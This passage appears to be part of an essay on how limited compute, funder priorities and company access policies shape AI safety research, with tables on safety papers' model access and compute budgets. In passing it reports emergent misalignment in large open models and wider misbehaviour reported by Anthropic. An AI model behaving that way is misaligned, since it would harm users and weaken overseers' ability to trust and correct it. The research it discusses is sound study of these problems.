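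Sara Hooker's 2020 idea of the "hardware lottery" is one explanation for how a field can settle on a single approach. As Klinger and colleagues summarise it, researchers adopt an idea partly because it is good and partly because it suits the available hardware, software and data. Many of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but it needed chips that could do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, turned out to be ideal. Deep learning's success then attracted money for more GPUs and larger datasets, which made it harder for other approaches to catch up.

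This account is plausible, but nobody can rerun history with different chips to test it. If it is right, giving safety researchers more GPU-hours has a drawback. Suppose somebody invents a kind of AI that is much easier to inspect but runs badly on GPUs. It would look worse than a language model on almost any machine a safety group could rent, and a grant of H100-hours would mainly help research on designs that already run well on GPUs.

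*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the number of AI papers written only by company researchers rose by about 105% between 2023 and 2024, and by another 20% in 2025. The number of academic papers still grew the most, presumably in absolute terms. Academics therefore remain active in AI research, even though they train few of its notable models.

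*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) covers more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Topics related to large language models grew exponentially. By 2025, reasoning, long texts and aligning models with people's preferences each accounted for more than 200 papers a year. But other topics didn't necessarily shrink, so these counts don't settle whether research has narrowed since 2020. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) treats narrowing as a cause for concern, but bases this on earlier studies.

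### What tight budgets are good for

Researchers with few chips have a strong reason to use them efficiently. Khandelwal and colleagues found settings for training Pythia-1B on four A100s with about a third of the GPU time its developers used. Gelles and colleagues list several cases in which researchers reproduced a company's work at lower cost or with a smaller model. Allen and Taufer write that academics have often responded to scarcity with creative ideas that later worked at a larger scale.

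Limited access to compute can shape what interpretability researchers build. The National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, lets its users share one loaded model. A company with plenty of chips has less reason to build something like it.

More compute might not bring a wider range of ideas. In the analysis by Klinger and colleagues, the organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, alongside Google and Microsoft. Some smaller universities in other countries seemed to cover more topics for their size. But the estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain, and the famous universities may be narrower because they specialise or work closely with companies.

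Finding efficient methods can also take a lot of compute. Khandelwal and colleagues used about 2,000 GPU-hours, more than many academics could spare, to test nearly 3,000 combinations of models, chips and settings. Some of the savings came from software that other people had spent years developing. A group with a moderate budget may be in the best position to find such savings, because it has enough chips to experiment and still has a reason to economise. Efficient methods don't help much with questions about behaviour that appears only in very large models.

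### Questions that funders choose

A researcher who can't afford an experiment has to persuade somebody else to pay for it. Allen and Taufer argue that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they think is most important. They present this as something the field should investigate, and don't measure how often it happens.

Even mild preferences from a compute provider could change what gets studied by influencing which proposals researchers submit. NAIRR's priority areas in September 2025 mentioned interpretability but not deception. An academic with one good idea in each area might sensibly submit the interpretability proposal first. If many applicants do the same, NAIRR will support more interpretability than deception research, even if its reviewers have no preference between them.

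Funders can also use this influence deliberately. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend giving public compute to research that companies are likely to neglect, such as scrutiny of large models, safety work and uncertain projects that combine different approaches. CAIS does something similar by accepting only safety projects for its cluster. Targeting neglected research seems a sensible use of a small budget, but the funder has to know which questions companies are neglecting, and companies don't publish everything they work on.

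Employers' influence is easier to see in an open conflict. Klinger and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, co-written by Google employees. Google opposed its publication and later parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leaders of its ethics research. Sponsors of outside research can have a less visible influence through the topics they support and their rules on publication.

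To study the effect of funders' priorities, somebody could use NAIRR's published project abstracts to check whether the same researchers described their work differently, or proposed different work, when NAIRR broadened its priorities beyond safe and trustworthy AI. This wouldn't show what the researchers would have done without NAIRR.

### What safety researchers actually use

The effect of limited access depends on the kind of safety research. Bucknall and Trager collected 66 safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023 and recorded how each paper's researchers accessed the models they studied. In the table, an "own model" is one built by the researchers or their organisation.

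| Research area | Papers | Own model | Open model | API | More than one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning, and interpretability researchers often needed to read or change a model's internal values. Evaluation papers mostly depended on a model's answers, which anyone with an API budget can get. Robustness researchers, who study how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar situations, often also wanted the model's probability for each possible next token.

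Researchers at private labs used their own models in 26 of 37 papers. Academics used a model they had built in just one of 18, and in 15 they used only APIs or only open models. The search for these papers began with work from five AI labs and then added papers that cited it, so it would have missed academic work that had little to do with those labs.

A few recent papers suggest that since 2023, GPU-hours have stopped being the clearest difference between insiders and outsiders.

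| Paper | Who did the work | Models studied | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | Mostly UK AISI and EleutherAI | Their own, with 6.9 billion parameters | 15,632 H100-hours per full run |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Geodesic, universities and UK AISI | Their own | About 20,000 H100-hours per run |
| *Steering RL Training* | A researcher joining a training programme | An open model with 4 billion parameters | About 2,000 GPU-hours |
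| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | Anthropic | A small open model, then an unreleased Claude | About 75 H200-hours per fault on the open model |

The two largest training experiments in the table came from public, non-profit and university groups, while the Anthropic team did most of its work on a small open model. The Anthropic team's main advantage was that it could then try the approach on Claude. Four papers are too few to show what is typical, and they don't cover the work that companies keep private. The Anthropic figure also leaves out the experiments on Claude, which may have needed far more compute.

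### From small models to frontier models

Studying small models is a good way to save compute if the results also hold for large ones. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed raised the problem of abilities that appear only in larger models. One studied how models keep track of variables, for example when a user says x stands for one word and y for another. GPT-4 did this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled, so the researcher wondered whether it was worth studying how the open model did it.

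Open models have improved since then, but size can still matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment mainly in the largest open models, so a group that could afford to test only the smaller ones might have concluded that the problem was rare or didn't exist.

A method can also work in a cheap experiment but make no clear difference in a company's real training system, as happened when Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4. The model's size, the way Anthropic trains it or the kind of task could explain this, so this one test doesn't show that size was the problem.

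The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a more encouraging result. After their agents succeeded on a small open model, an agent did the same kind of work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed nearly as much of the safety gap as the released model did. The process of searching for a fix therefore carried over to a frontier model. This is a weaker result than a particular fix carrying over, because the agent could keep adjusting its methods to suit Claude.

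Results from frontier models can also fail to transfer to open models, as Golechha and colleagues found when they looked in open models for the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic had reported. Researchers could therefore be wrong to assume transfer in either direction.

Outsiders can reduce the risk that a finding won't hold in larger models by repeating an experiment on several sizes of model from the same family. An effect that grows steadily from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters is more likely to exist in a larger model than one that appears at a single size. In the papers Bucknall and Trager studied, both alignment and evaluation researchers used such model families heavily. Testing several sizes takes more compute than testing one, and it can still miss an effect that begins only above the largest size tested.

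### Findings that outsiders cannot check

When a company doesn't reveal how it trained a model, outside researchers may be unable to explain what they observe, and may drop comparisons they would otherwise make. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who tried to explain a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on people's ratings of its answers. After publication, the author learned this was wrong, so the explanations no longer applied. Another group decided not to compare two sets of OpenAI models because it couldn't tell whether they had started from the same base model.

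Companies also seem to share less of their code. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 81% of the purely academic teams released their code. Besiroglu and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate a rate of about 49% for purely company teams. The sample is small, so the real gap could be much smaller or larger. The gap is also a correlation, and companies may have good reasons to withhold some code, such as preventing misuse.

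*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) concluded that the APIs of the time were too limited for many kinds of outside research and evaluation. Company policies can also rule out tests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* criticizes them for not letting researchers bypass the safeguards of models such as ChatGPT and Claude, even to look for threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for outside evaluators.

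*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides an evaluator's needs into access to the model, information about it and enough time. A shortage of any one can spoil a study. An evaluator with three days of full access may not finish a test that takes an agent a week, and one who has months of access but doesn't know how the company trained the model may misread the results.

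METR and Apollo Research now have much of this at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they can check some claims that no outsider could have checked in 2023. But suppose a university group wants to know why one of Wen and colleagues' best methods made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. It would still need to repeat the experiment in Anthropic's training system, which it can't do without Anthropic's agreement.
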